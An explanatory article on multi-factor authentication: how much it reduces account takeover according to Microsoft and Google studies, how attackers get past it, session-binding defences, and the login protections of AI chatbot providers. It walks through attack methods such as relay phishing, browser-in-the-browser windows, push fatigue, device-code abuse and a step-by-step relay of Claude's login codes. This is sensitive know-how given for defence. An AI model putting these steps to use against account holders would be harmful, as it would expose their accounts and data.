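| AAL3 | Possession of a device-bound key, plus a PIN, biometric or password | Required | No | After 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity |

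The 12-hour limit is compulsory, while the other times are recommendations. After an hour without activity at AAL2, a service may let the user continue with just a password or biometric if the old session token is still there. At AAL3, the user must repeat the full login. The time limits also restrict how long a thief can use a copied session token, which would last at most 12 hours at AAL3 but could last a month at AAL1.

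Both a password with a text-message code and a synced passkey can meet AAL2, although only the passkey resists phishing. A customer who reads that a service meets AAL2 knows that it offers phishing-resistant login, but not whether it requires anyone to use it. NIST requires federal staff, contractors and partners to use phishing-resistant login for federal systems.

Passwords are still accepted as one of the factors at every level. NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone and eight for one used with a second factor. It also forbids services from requiring a mixture of symbols or regular password changes. Temoshok and colleagues explain that people respond to such requirements predictably, for example by turning "password" into "Password1!". They add that length and complexity don't protect a password against phishing or malware that records typing.

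### The methods compared

The table covers attackers who already have the password, if the account uses one. The guessing figures for codes are based on NIST's maximum of 100 attempts. "Resistant" under phishing means a fake website can't obtain a usable proof. Costs are rough and exclude staff time, which can cost more than the equipment when people get locked out.

| Method | Guessing | Phishing | Phone-number hijack | Device theft | Cost | How users lose access |
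|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App code | About 3 in 10,000 | Not resistant | Resistant | The thief must unlock the phone | Free app | Losing or replacing the phone without a backup |
| Text-message code | About 1 in 10,000 | Not resistant | Not resistant | The code may show on a locked screen, or the thief may move the SIM to another phone | A small charge to the service for each message | Losing the phone or number, or having no signal |
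| Push prompt with number matching | The user would have to guess a number on the attacker's screen | Not resistant | Resistant if the app is tied to the phone and not the number | The thief must unlock the phone | Free app, plus the service's running costs | Losing the phone or having no internet connection |
| Smart card | Not practical without the card | Resistant | Resistant | The thief needs the PIN and gets at most ten attempts | Card, reader and certificate system, usually the most expensive option | Losing the card, forgetting the PIN or letting the certificate expire |
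| Security key | Not practical without the key | Resistant | Resistant | The thief needs the PIN, if the site requires one | Tens of dollars per key, and each user needs a spare | Losing every registered key |
| Synced passkey | Not practical without a device or the cloud account | Resistant | Resistant, unless the number can be used to recover the cloud account | The thief must unlock the device | Free with most recent phones and computers | Losing both the devices and the cloud account |

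## How much does multi-factor authentication reduce account takeover?

MFA prevents most takeovers that start with a stolen or guessed password. The best-known estimate, from a study of business accounts in 2022, is that it reduces the risk by 99.2%. That figure depends on some questionable assumptions, and protection varies a lot with the login method and the attacker.

### Microsoft's comparison of business accounts

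*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) compared accounts with and without MFA on Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login system for organisations. All six authors worked at Microsoft. They began with active users whose accounts had shown suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. Specialists examined the logs of a sample of these accounts and decided whether somebody had broken into each one.

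Microsoft misses many account takeovers, so the researchers used an epidemiological method for counting underreported events. They estimated what share of all takeovers the specialists had found, then divided the number found by that share, with a small correction for bias.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers the specialists found | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of takeovers found (95% range) | 2.20% to 3.01% | 0.18% to 0.26% |
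| Estimated takeovers in total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts taken over in five months | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

MFA cuts the risk of account takeover by 99.22% (1 − 0.0079/1.0071), so about one in 125 takeovers would still happen. An organisation with 10,000 accounts could expect about 100 takeovers in five months without MFA. With MFA, it could expect about 0.8 in the same period, or nearly two a year. A single takeover may be enough to let an attacker into the organisation's network.

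Much of the 99.22% comes from the adjustment for takeovers that nobody found. The percentages imply that the two groups were similar in size, with about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without. The specialists found ten times as many takeovers in the group without MFA, which alone would be a cut of about 91%. The rest comes from the estimate that they found one in 39 takeovers of MFA accounts but only one in 466 of the others. This gap is possible because organisations that require MFA may also watch their accounts more closely. But the paper doesn't explain how the researchers recognised takeovers that no specialist had reviewed, and the result depends heavily on this.

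Meyer and colleagues also looked at 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked. Of these, 7,861 had MFA and had definitely been attacked with the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks, so attackers got into about 113 accounts. The researchers call this a reduction in risk, but they had no comparison group without MFA, so 98.6% is only the share of attacks that failed. The actual reduction in risk is probably close to that, because an attacker with the right password would usually get into an account that asked for nothing else.

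This result is more useful than the 99.2% figure to someone whose password has already leaked. Among the methods compared, text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time, app codes 0.99% and app notifications 0.97%. Text messages therefore stopped 98.3% of attacks, compared with about 99% for the app. That difference is smaller than it sounds when Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective.

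### Google's results by method and attacker

Google asks for extra proof when a login looks suspicious, even if the user has never turned on MFA. Google's study, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), reports how often hijackers failed to provide that proof between February and May 2018, and separates crude attacks from skilled ones.

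The sample contained 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who targeted a particular victim. The table shows the share of challenges that the attacker did not pass, with the margin of error where it exceeds two percentage points.

| Proof that Google asked for | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Stopped both attacks |
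| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| App code | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% (±3) | Too few cases |
| The user's recovery phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| The place of the last login | 100% (±28) | 10% | Too few cases |

Almost any challenge stopped the bots, partly because some of them only checked whether a password worked and never attempted the challenge. Phishers did much better against questions, since a fake page can ask the victim for the answer. Prompts worked better than text messages, perhaps because Google's prompt showed the login's location and type of device, so some victims noticed that the login wasn't theirs.

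The perfect score for security keys is based on very few cases. The margin of error of 28 points suggests about a dozen phishing attempts, and a method that fails one time in five would stop twelve in a row about 7% of the time. A stronger reason to trust security keys is that the browser won't use a key on a site it wasn't registered with.

These percentages describe single challenges, and an attacker may get several. Successful targeted attacks involved between one and nine challenges. If a text-message code stopped 76% of attempts and attempts were independent, an attacker who made three would get in 56% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a persistent attacker clearly has better odds than those in the table. The study also counted a challenge as a success for Google if the attacker skipped it to try another, as phishers did with 38% of text-message codes. Google's defences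 as a whole kept out 92% of attacks that began with phishing, which is lower than the figures for text messages or prompts alone.

Google doesn't demand this proof at every login because doing so would lock out too many users. Google (2019) reported that 38% of users in one experiment didn't have their phone with them when challenged. Doerfler and colleagues found that people who had chosen to use two-factor login passed 82% of text-message challenges, compared with 45% for a random sample of users on familiar devices or networks. A service that makes MFA compulsory therefore needs a fallback for people who can't complete it, but phishers will use that fallback too if it is an easy question.

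### Google's staff, Cloudflare and Snowflake

Google began requiring its staff to use security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. A workforce of that size would have had about 24 takeovers of all kinds in 18 months at the rate Microsoft's researchers estimated for accounts with MFA. Google's staff are also more attractive targets than the average office worker, so zero is a very good result if Google's security team would have noticed most takeovers. Google didn't say how many accounts it had lost when staff used codes, so the improvement from switching to keys is unknown.

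Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, had a more direct test in July 2022, when attackers texted its staff a link to a copy of the company's login page. Three employees entered their passwords, according to Plushcap's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022). Cloudflare had given every employee a security key and required it for every application, and it found that the attackers had not got into any of its systems (Cloudflare, 2022). A similar attack around the same time succeeded against Twilio, a communications company.

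Three stolen passwords are a tiny sample, but in this case security keys worked even after people had been fooled. Cloudflare thought the attack would have breached most organisations. It also credits security products that it sells, so the keys may not have stopped the attack alone. Cloudflare's *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022), a marketing piece, reports that the company had seen no successful account takeovers since keys replaced one-time codes.

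In 2024 a criminal group used stolen passwords to log in to customer accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data company. The group copied the customers' data and demanded money. Mandiant, which investigated, found that the accounts didn't have MFA and that infostealer malware had taken most of the passwords, some as early as 2020. Victims included Ticketmaster and AT&T, and Mandiant and Snowflake warned roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected.

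Passwords stolen in 2020 still worked in 2024, whereas a session token stolen in 2020 would almost certainly have expired. With MFA, those passwords alone would not have been enough to log in. However, the case can't show how much MFA reduces risk, because the attackers may have picked the accounts that needed only a password.

### Does the 99% figure still hold?

Microsoft's study did not assign MFA at random, so other differences between the accounts may explain some of the reduction. An organisation that requires MFA probably also closes old accounts and trains its staff. If accounts with MFA would have had only a fifth of the usual risk without it, the true reduction from MFA would be about 96%. The study could also understate MFA's effect, because organisations often protect their most valuable accounts first, and those attract more attacks.

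MFA also protects an account partly because many other accounts don't have it. A criminal with a million leaked passwords can skip every account that requires a code and still find plenty that don't. If every account had MFA, criminals would have more reason to learn how to beat it. Meyer and colleagues report that MFA use grew by more than 400% between 2019 and 2022, and it has had four more years to spread.

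Attackers seem to be adjusting to MFA. Microsoft (2025) says in its yearly *Digital Defense Report* that phishing-resistant MFA is forcing them towards other methods, such as stealing session tokens. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys as bait, then used MFA to keep their access to the victim's account.

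MFA could become less effective if techniques that get around it became more common. For a rough estimate, suppose that every takeover of an MFA account in 2022 used such a technique, and that these techniques worked equally often on accounts without MFA. If they became ten times as common and nothing else changed, MFA would cut the risk of takeover by about 93% instead of 99.2%. It would still be well worth having, but the share of takeovers it fails to prevent would rise from 0.8% to about 7%.

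MFA's effect also depends on the kind of attack. More than 97% of the identity attacks Microsoft counted from April to June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords in bulk, while token-stealing malware made up 2.4% and adversary-in-the-middle phishing 0.24%. Most guesses fail whether or not the account has MFA, so not every failed guess can be credited to MFA. In one campaign against 12.2 million accounts, only 1.5% of login attempts had the right password and then reached an MFA check. Microsoft interprets this low share as a sign that few of those accounts had MFA.

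The mix of methods among successful attacks could be very different from the mix among all attacks. In 100,000 attacks with Microsoft's proportions, guessing would cause about 97 takeovers if one guess in 1,000 worked. Token theft and adversary-in-the-middle attacks would together cause about 1,300 if half of them worked. These success rates are invented, but they show how a defence could stop nearly all attacks and still miss most takeovers.

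Microsoft has not always distinguished between these measures. The 2025 report claims that MFA "reduces the risk of identity compromise by more than 99%", but gives no calculation. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), which publicised the report, says instead that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. That conflicts with the report's own count, in which token theft alone, which gets around ordinary MFA, made up 2.4% of attacks. The report also says that MFA blocks more than 99% of attackers who have a valid password, although Microsoft's own researchers had measured 98.6%.

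The summary of the report's next edition, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards but doesn't put a number on their effect (Microsoft, 2026). The 2022 data therefore still seem to be the best basis for an overall estimate. They safely support the conclusion that MFA cuts takeovers that begin with a password by more than 90%, but not a figure precise to decimal places.

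### Do the results apply to AI accounts?

None of these studies reports separate results for AI accounts, and no published study seems to. The nearest figure comes from a guide to the 2026 report, in which Microsoft (2026) says identity and credential abuse made up 10% of the attack activity it saw against AI systems on its Azure cloud. This figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or whether the accounts had MFA.

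The results for stolen passwords should carry over fairly well to AI systems, because the login is often the same. A Claude user can log in with a Google account, the kind that Doerfler and colleagues studied, and many companies reach Azure's AI services through the login system that Meyer and colleagues studied. The evidence for security keys should carry over best, since the browser checks the site's address the same way for a chatbot as for a bank.

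For people who work at an AI company, the column for targeted attackers is a better guide than the 99% figure. Someone trying to steal model weights won't give up just because one employee's account requires a code. Codes sent by text message stopped only 76% of targeted attacks in 2018, and Google's and Cloudflare's experience suggests that security keys would do much better.

The risk of takeover for AI accounts today is probably different from the risk for business accounts in 2022, and could be higher or lower. About 1% of business accounts without MFA were taken over in five months of 2022, before there was much of a market for stolen AI access. At the 2022 rate for accounts with MFA, a service with 100 million users would still have about 7,900 takeovers every five months.

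Google's results also can't show how often phishers would get past Claude's emailed login links. Phishers passed 8% of Google's challenges that sent a code to a backup email address, but they already had the password and needed the code as well, whereas Claude's links work without a password.

None of the percentages apply to API keys, because programs use them without going through a login.

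## How do attackers get past multi-factor authentication?

Attackers get past MFA by tricking someone during a login, by bypassing the normal login, or by stealing the session token the website issues afterwards. A security key blocks nearly all the login tricks, but it does much less against bypasses and doesn't protect the session token at all.

### During the login

Adversary-in-the-middle phishing, which relays the victim's login through a fake site, no longer takes much skill. Island's *NovaCookies at Scale* describes a service that criminals can rent to attack Microsoft 365 accounts this way. Its customers have targeted hundreds of organisations. Some of their links look trustworthy because they pass through genuine Google login addresses on the way to the fake site. Blocking one fake site achieves little because the criminals can quickly replace it.

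Phishers also use AI companies' names as bait. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a campaign from 20 to 22 April 2026 that reached people at more than 2,000 organisations. The emails told recipients their Claude accounts had broken Anthropic's rules and that they could appeal through a link in an attached PDF. The link led through several pages with Claude's logo to a final page, which was offline by the time Microsoft investigated. Microsoft believes this page showed a Microsoft login and relayed the login to the real site. If so, the attackers wanted work accounts, which may give access to a company's email and cloud services as well as its AI tools.

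A security key stops this attack, because the browser won't use the real site's key on a fake one.

Some phishers run the attack by hand. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) covers research by Oleg Zaytsev and Ofek Ronen of Island, a browser security company. They found websites that posed as advertising tools for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI products. One appeared on 16 September, just over a week after Meta launched the AI agent it imitated. Each site invited visitors to connect their business accounts, and the attack then went as follows:

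1. The visitor clicks "Connect", and a login window seems to open with a genuine address such as accounts.google.com. The window is only a drawing inside the fake page, a trick called browser-in-the-browser.
2. The visitor types a password, and the attacker tries it on the real site.
3. The attacker sees which second factor the real site wants and shows the visitor a matching screen. It might ask for a text-message code, an app code, an approval on the phone or a matching number.
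4. The visitor completes that step, and the attacker gets in. The attacker can also reject a code that the visitor has typed, presumably to get a fresh one.

These sites targeted logins for Google, Meta, TikTok and Okta, not chatbot accounts. A stolen Google login could still give an attacker access to a Claude account, since Claude accepts Google logins.

The common advice to check the address bar doesn't help here, because the fake window shows the right address. The browser still has the phishing site loaded, so it wouldn't let a security key sign for Google. But the attacker chooses which screen to show, so if the account also accepts text-message codes, the attacker can ask for one of those instead.

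In a push fatigue attack, the attacker sends the victim repeated push prompts, which takes only the victim's password and no fake site. If the victim has a 1% chance of approving each prompt, by accident or to make the prompts stop, the attacker has about a 40% chance of getting in after 50 prompts. Number matching prevents careless approvals, but a live attacker can pass the number on to the victim, as the advertising portals show. A security key stops push fatigue because the request has to come from a device the key is connected to, so a remote attacker can't send it a prompt.

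In a SIM swap, an attacker takes over the victim's phone number and receives their text-message codes. If the website also resets passwords by text message, the attacker can get both factors from the same number. A security key doesn't depend on the phone network, so a SIM swap doesn't help the attacker unless the account still accepts codes sent to that number.

### Help desks and account recovery

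In January 2026, a group that Mandiant tracks as UNC6661 phoned employees at the companies it was targeting. According to Briefly's *Mandiant Finds ShinyHunters Using Vishing to Steal MFA and Breach SaaS Platforms*, the callers pretended to be IT staff and told employees to update their MFA settings. They gave employees a link to a fake login page that collected passwords and codes. TechNadu's *Mandiant Reports ShinyHunters Extortion Tactics, Vishing, and SSO Compromise Target Cloud Environments* reports that the attackers then registered their own device for MFA.

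A single code would have given these attackers one session, but registering their own device on the account let them log in whenever they liked. Changing the password wouldn't remove that device, so a victim also has to check the list of registered devices. TechNadu recommends phishing-resistant MFA because a security key would have made the fake page useless.

An attacker can also phone the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone or key, and ask for a reset. A security key can't prevent this, because the help desk can remove the key from the account or let the caller register a new one. Employees do lose keys, so a company can't refuse every such request, but it can require proof of identity before a reset and alert the employee through contact details already on file.

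Automated recovery by email has the same weakness, because an attacker who can read the mailbox can bypass the normal login. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, an optional setting for ChatGPT, turns off account recovery by email and through the support team. Its users must register two passkeys or security keys instead, according to The Next Web.

### Tricks that use the real website

A device code lets someone log in on a machine that has no convenient keyboard or browser, such as a television. The machine displays a short code. The owner types it into the real website on a phone or laptop and logs in there, and the website gives the machine its own access tokens.

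Securonix's *Trusted Login, Stolen Session* describes phishers who abuse this feature. The attacker starts the process on their own machine and sends the code to the victim with a plausible story. The victim enters it on Microsoft's genuine login page and completes MFA, and Microsoft issues the tokens to the attacker. The attackers then searched victims' mailboxes and created inbox rules. In some cases they registered a device and got a Primary Refresh Token within minutes, which can give access to many Microsoft services without another login.

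A security key doesn't stop device-code phishing. The victim logs in on the real site, so the browser's check succeeds and the signature is valid. The key proves who is logging in and to which site, but not which machine will receive the tokens. A company can block device-code logins for staff who don't need them.

Consent tricks exploit the same gap. An attacker creates an app with a harmless name and asks the victim to let it read their email or files. If the victim clicks "Allow", the app gets its own token, even if the victim logged in with a security key. Employers can limit this by requiring an administrator to approve new apps.

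UNC6993, one of the groups behind the LLMjacking cases, tricked people into handing over their access tokens. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a page that posed as a portal for joining a group of LLM users. It told visitors to open the AI service's real website, copy a block of data and paste it into the portal. The data contained an active access token, which let UNC6993 in without a password or a second factor.

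Google's description doesn't include the AI service's name or the number of victims. A security key would not have stopped the attack, because the victims had already logged in. The best warning sign is the request to paste in raw login data from another site, which an ordinary sign-up never requires.

In other cases in the same report, attackers used an employee's cloud credentials to create new access keys, which programs can use without MFA.

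### A flaw that skipped the second factor

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had found a way to skip the second factor in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. They planned to use this bypass against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

The attackers still needed a valid username and password. The flaw came from an exception a developer had written into the program, which trusted something it shouldn't have. Google doesn't say what was wrongly trusted.

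The fault was in the software, which let the attacker in without enforcing the second-factor check. Nobody guessed a code, intercepted one or tricked a user into revealing one. A similar exception could let an attacker past a security key just as easily, because the key gives no protection if the server doesn't require its signature. Until the program is corrected, the password is the only barrier, so a long password that the owner uses nowhere else still matters.

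Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The code had tutorial-style comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Conventional testing tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, but this program was running as its developer had written it. Google says AI models are getting better at working out what a developer intended and detecting where an exception contradicts it. Attackers may therefore find more such flaws, although developers can use the same models to look for them first.

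### After the login

A security key can't stop a thief from replaying a copied session token, because the website has already accepted the key's signature and doesn't require another.

Attackers usually get the token with malware, but not always. In 2023, an intruder accessed an Okta customer-support system that held recordings of browser traffic. IT Brew's *How vendors are responding to token theft* (2025) notes that the recordings contained session tokens.

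In late August 2026, Anthropic began signing users out of Claude because infostealers had copied their sessions. The email to affected users, quoted in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026), named five infostealers on Windows (Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed) and one, Atomic Stealer, on a small number of Macs. Phones and tablets did not seem to be affected. Anthropic had no reason to think the malware came from Claude, and one user traced their infection to a pirated game.

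Signing users out made the stolen tokens useless. Anthropic also removed saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised Claude charges. It told users to take the following steps in order:

1. Scan the computer and remove the malware.
2. Set a new password and turn on two-factor authentication for the email account they use with Claude.
3. Change any passwords saved in a browser, and check card statements if the browser also stored payment details.
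4. Add a payment method to Claude again if they want to keep paying for it.

The malware has to be removed first because it could also copy the new passwords and the next session token. Two-factor authentication on the mailbox wouldn't have prevented the original theft, but it helps afterwards because the infostealer may have copied the mailbox password, and anyone who can read the mailbox can request a new Claude login link. Zorz adds that users should end their sessions on other websites, since the malware probably copied those tokens too.

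Zorz doesn't give the number of accounts involved. The report also warns of copycat emails, and phishers had already imitated a notice from Anthropic in the fake appeals in April. Users can avoid the risk by typing Claude's address into the browser instead of following a link in the email.

### Binding a session to one device

Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger of Google conclude in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying a browser's cookies, whatever the operating system. Google has developed device bound session credentials (DBSC) with help from Microsoft. DBSC makes a stolen cookie nearly useless on another computer, but doesn't stop the theft.

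Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, sets out the process for website developers:

1. The user logs in normally. The server's reply includes an offer to bind the session to the device.
2. The browser creates a key pair for this session. The private key stays in a security chip, which is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on Windows or the Secure Enclave on a Mac.
3. The browser sends the public key to the server. The server saves it with the session and replaces the long-lasting cookie with one that expires in minutes.
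4. The browser sends the short-lived cookie with each request, as it would any other cookie.
5. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the next request and asks for a new cookie. The server replies with a challenge.
6. The chip signs the challenge, and the server checks the signature against the saved public key. If it matches, the server issues a new cookie and the browser sends the request it was holding.

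The user doesn't have to do anything after step 1. A thief on another computer can use a copied cookie until it expires but can't renew it without the chip.

In Rubery's example, a ten-minute cookie replaces one that lasts 30 days, which cuts the time a thief has to use a stolen cookie by a factor of up to 4,320. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials*, recommends three to five minutes. Either lifetime would badly damage the trade in infostealer logs, because the cookies would expire long before most buyers could use them. But an automated thief could still make about 10,000 model calls in ten minutes at the rate in the Jet Night case, about 17 calls a second.

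Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for sessions with this protection. They don't give a figure, and Google is evaluating its own product, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

### Which browsers and websites support it

Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, keeps a list of browser support, which he last checked in October 2026.

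| Browser | Windows | Mac | Linux and phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes, since version 145 or 146 | Gradual release since version 147 | No |
| Edge | Yes, since version 147 | Probably, since version 147 | No |
| Safari | Not available | Under discussion | Under discussion for iPhones |
| Firefox | No, and Mozilla opposes the design | No | No |

Even a current version of Chrome on a Mac may lack the feature. Helme found in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that Google had put his browser in a comparison group with the necessary key storage switched off.

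Each website must also add support, as Google has for its own accounts. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), DBSC has been generally available in Chrome on Windows since 28 May for business and personal accounts. It is on by default for business customers, whose administrators can't turn it off. Okta is testing a similar feature for single sign-on on Windows and Mac computers that its customers manage. Report URI, the web security service where Helme works, had enabled DBSC for 10% of its users when he wrote about the Mac release.

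When someone logs in to Claude with a Google account, binding the Google session to a device leaves the Claude session unbound. An infostealer could still steal a usable Claude token unless Claude's website also supported DBSC. Malware could also use an open Google session to start a new Claude session. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), deals with this by letting the second website require the same device key as the first. Ackerman and colleagues list this feature as still in development.

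DBSC can also fall back to weaker protection. If a device has no suitable chip, the session continues with an ordinary cookie. Some websites keep a long-lasting cookie as a backup in case the chip is busy or the renewal fails. Rubery recommends that these sites still require the short-lived cookie for sensitive operations, since a thief could otherwise use a stolen backup cookie.

In May 2025, Thomson (2025) proposed that W3C's design reviewers record an "unsatisfied" verdict on DBSC, and suggested an approach closer to how cookies already work. An earlier attempt called Token Binding failed for practical reasons. It tied cookies to the encrypted connection, which on large websites often ends at an intermediate server instead of the one that handles logins. Delitz points out that DBSC avoids this problem because it uses ordinary web requests.

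### Proof-of-possession tokens

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) protects the access tokens that apps use. The main difference from DBSC is that a DPoP app signs every request, whereas a DBSC browser signs only when it needs a new cookie. A stolen DPoP token is therefore useless on its own, but a stolen DBSC cookie works for a few minutes.

DPoP works only if malware can't also copy the app's private key. IT Brew notes that Okta has supported DPoP since 2023, but that storing keys so they can't be exported takes some work. Okta recommends DPoP in its advice on stolen AI credentials.

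DPoP and DBSC do not replace phishing-resistant login. In adversary-in-the-middle phishing, the attacker's server completes the login, so it can register its own key and receive a session bound to the attacker's machine. An attacker who starts a device-code login can do the same. An account therefore needs a security key to protect the login from fake sites and DBSC to protect the session from thieves on other machines.

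### Shorter sessions, fresh logins and detection

Websites that don't support DBSC can end sessions sooner. This limits how long a stolen token works, unless the thief also has a refresh token. Okta found that most of the JWTs in its infostealer logs lasted between a few minutes and an hour, and that longer-lived tokens were used to get new ones. Shortening only the access token's lifetime may therefore help very little. Frequent logins also annoy users and make them more likely to type passwords without thinking.

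A better option is to require a fresh login before sensitive actions, which on an AI account include creating an API key, registering a new MFA device, changing the payment method and exporting conversations. A thief who creates an API key during a ten-minute session may be able to use it for months. If the website first required a new signature from a security key, a remote thief with only the session token couldn't create the API key. A code would give less protection, because a phisher still in contact with the victim can ask for another.

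Websites can also look for signs that someone else is using a session. Okta's product checks a session again when its internet address or device changes, and lets an administrator log the user out of many applications at once. Thieves use "anti-detect" browsers to help them load stolen sessions and avoid security checks, and proxies to hide their location. Legitimate users also travel and change networks, so strict rules will sometimes log them out.

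Companies can set stricter rules than consumer services, such as allowing an AI account to accept requests only from the company's own network. A token stolen from a laptop then won't work from the thief's computer. Some organisations also search infostealer logs for their users' credentials and cancel any they find. This can work well if the thief hasn't used the token yet, but it can't undo anything already done with it.

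### Malware on the victim's own computer

None of these measures fully protects a computer that an attacker still controls. W3C's draft states that DBSC won't stop someone with malware on the device from using the browser's session. The malware can't copy the private key, but it can probably get the chip to sign with it, as any program running under the user's account can. It could read conversations or create API keys, and the requests would come from the victim's usual device and address.

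Requiring a fresh login makes this harder but not impossible. Malware could wait until the user touches a security key for a legitimate reason, then act in the session that follows. Phones have similar problems. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that can record a victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it to get back into the device.

Malware already on the computer when a session begins can do more lasting damage. W3C warns that an attacker who controls the browser at that moment can bind the session to their own key. The attacker could then keep using the session from another computer, even after the victim removed the malware. Even if every website used DBSC, Anthropic's advice to clean the computer before doing anything else would still be right, and users would still need to end their old sessions afterwards.

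Forcing malware to work on the victim's computer makes theft less profitable, because the attacker has to keep each infected machine under control and can't just sell a file of cookies. W3C also expects the activity to be easier to detect. This should discourage criminals who want cheap access to thousands of AI accounts, but it would matter much less to someone who wants one engineer's access to model weights and is willing to wait.

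## What sign-in protection do AI providers offer or require?

Most chatbot accounts still depend on a password or access to an email account. Stronger sign-in methods are usually optional, and OpenAI requires security keys only for a small group of cybersecurity specialists.

### Ordinary accounts

A ChatGPT user can add a passkey, which then becomes the default way to log in. But anyone who knows the password can still click "Try another method" and type it instead, so a user who adds a passkey should also turn on MFA.

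*How to tell if your AI platforms' accounts have been hacked* (2026), a TechCrunch guide reprinted by Ammon News, compares ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity. Claude is the only one of the three without MFA. The table combines the guide with the companies' own instructions.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual login | Password or passkey | Google account or emailed link | Emailed code or link |
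| MFA | Optional | None of its own | Optional |
| List of active sessions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ending sessions | One at a time or all at once | One at a time or all at once | All at once |
| Getting back in | Emailed code, then a new password | Google account or emailed link | Emailed code or link |

With ChatGPT too, anyone who can read the user's email can reset the account password. If the account has MFA, the attacker should still need the second factor.

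Users sign in to Google's Gemini with a Google account, and normally sign in to Microsoft's Copilot with a Microsoft account. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* lists both companies among those that already support the FIDO2 standards. GitHub Copilot, a separate coding tool, uses a GitHub account. According to GitHub's *Authenticating with a passkey*, a passkey replaces both the password and the second factor on GitHub, and can also confirm sensitive actions.

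Gemini uses the owner's Google account, so someone who has secured that account doesn't need to do anything more. However, a thief who gets into the account can reach both the chatbot and the owner's email. The login options for Grok, xAI's chatbot, are unconfirmed, so its users may want to check their security settings for MFA and a list of sessions.

### Claude's dependence on the mailbox

With Claude's emailed login links, there is no Claude password to guess, reuse or leak, but anyone who can read the user's mailbox can log in. Anthropic's *Logging in to your Console account* describes the same links for the Claude Console, so someone with access to a developer's mailbox could also create API keys.

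The best protection is a security key or passkey on the email account, with weaker login methods turned off. Even that may not stop phishing, because Claude's verification code can be passed on like any other code:

1. The victim types an email address on a fake Claude page, and the attacker enters it on the real one.
2. Anthropic sends the victim a genuine login email.
3. The victim clicks the link. Because the request came from another device, Claude shows a verification code.
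4. The fake page asks for the code, and the attacker enters it on the real site.

The attacker never gets into the mailbox. Anthropic may have other checks that would catch this attack, but a Claude account is no safer than the mailbox and may be less safe.

A user who always logs in through Google with a security key is less likely to fall for this. But Anthropic doesn't mention a way to turn off emailed login links, so an attacker could still request one. Users can disconnect Google and rely on links alone, but if they use a Gmail address, their Google account still controls access to Claude.

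### What employers can enforce

Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can set up single sign-on and then require employees to use it, according to Anthropic. A company's own login system can then require a security key. If single sign-on were optional, an employee could avoid the key by signing in with an emailed link. Anthropic recommends testing single sign-on before requiring it, presumably because a mistake could lock out the whole company.

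Employees with ChatGPT accounts managed through single sign-on also use their company's login, and OpenAI treats any passkey they add as a form of MFA. They can't use OpenAI's strictest setting, Advanced Account Security, which is only for personal accounts. OpenAI may turn the setting off if an employer takes over managing an account. An employee of a company with a weak login system may therefore have less protection than someone with a free ChatGPT account, although OpenAI expects to extend the setting to businesses.

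### Advanced Account Security

OpenAI launched Advanced Account Security, which protects both ChatGPT and Codex, on 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) recommends it for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists, elected officials and political dissidents. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* reports that people with free accounts can also use it.

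To enrol, a user registers at least two passkeys or security keys, one of which must work on more than one device. Security keys and synced passkeys meet that condition, but a passkey stored only on a laptop may not. The user also saves recovery keys, which are single-use emergency codes. OpenAI then signs the account out everywhere, which should remove a thief who is using a copied session token.

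OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains what changes after that:

- OpenAI no longer accepts the password, or login codes sent by email or text message.
- Nobody can recover the account through the mailbox or phone number.
- Sessions end sooner, though OpenAI doesn't say how much sooner.
- The owner gets an email about each login.
- OpenAI doesn't train its models on the account's conversations.

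These rules remove the weaker methods that a phisher would otherwise ask for. They also protect against an attacker who contacts customer support posing as the owner. Support staff can explain the recovery options, but they can't reset the password, add a new key or turn the setting off.

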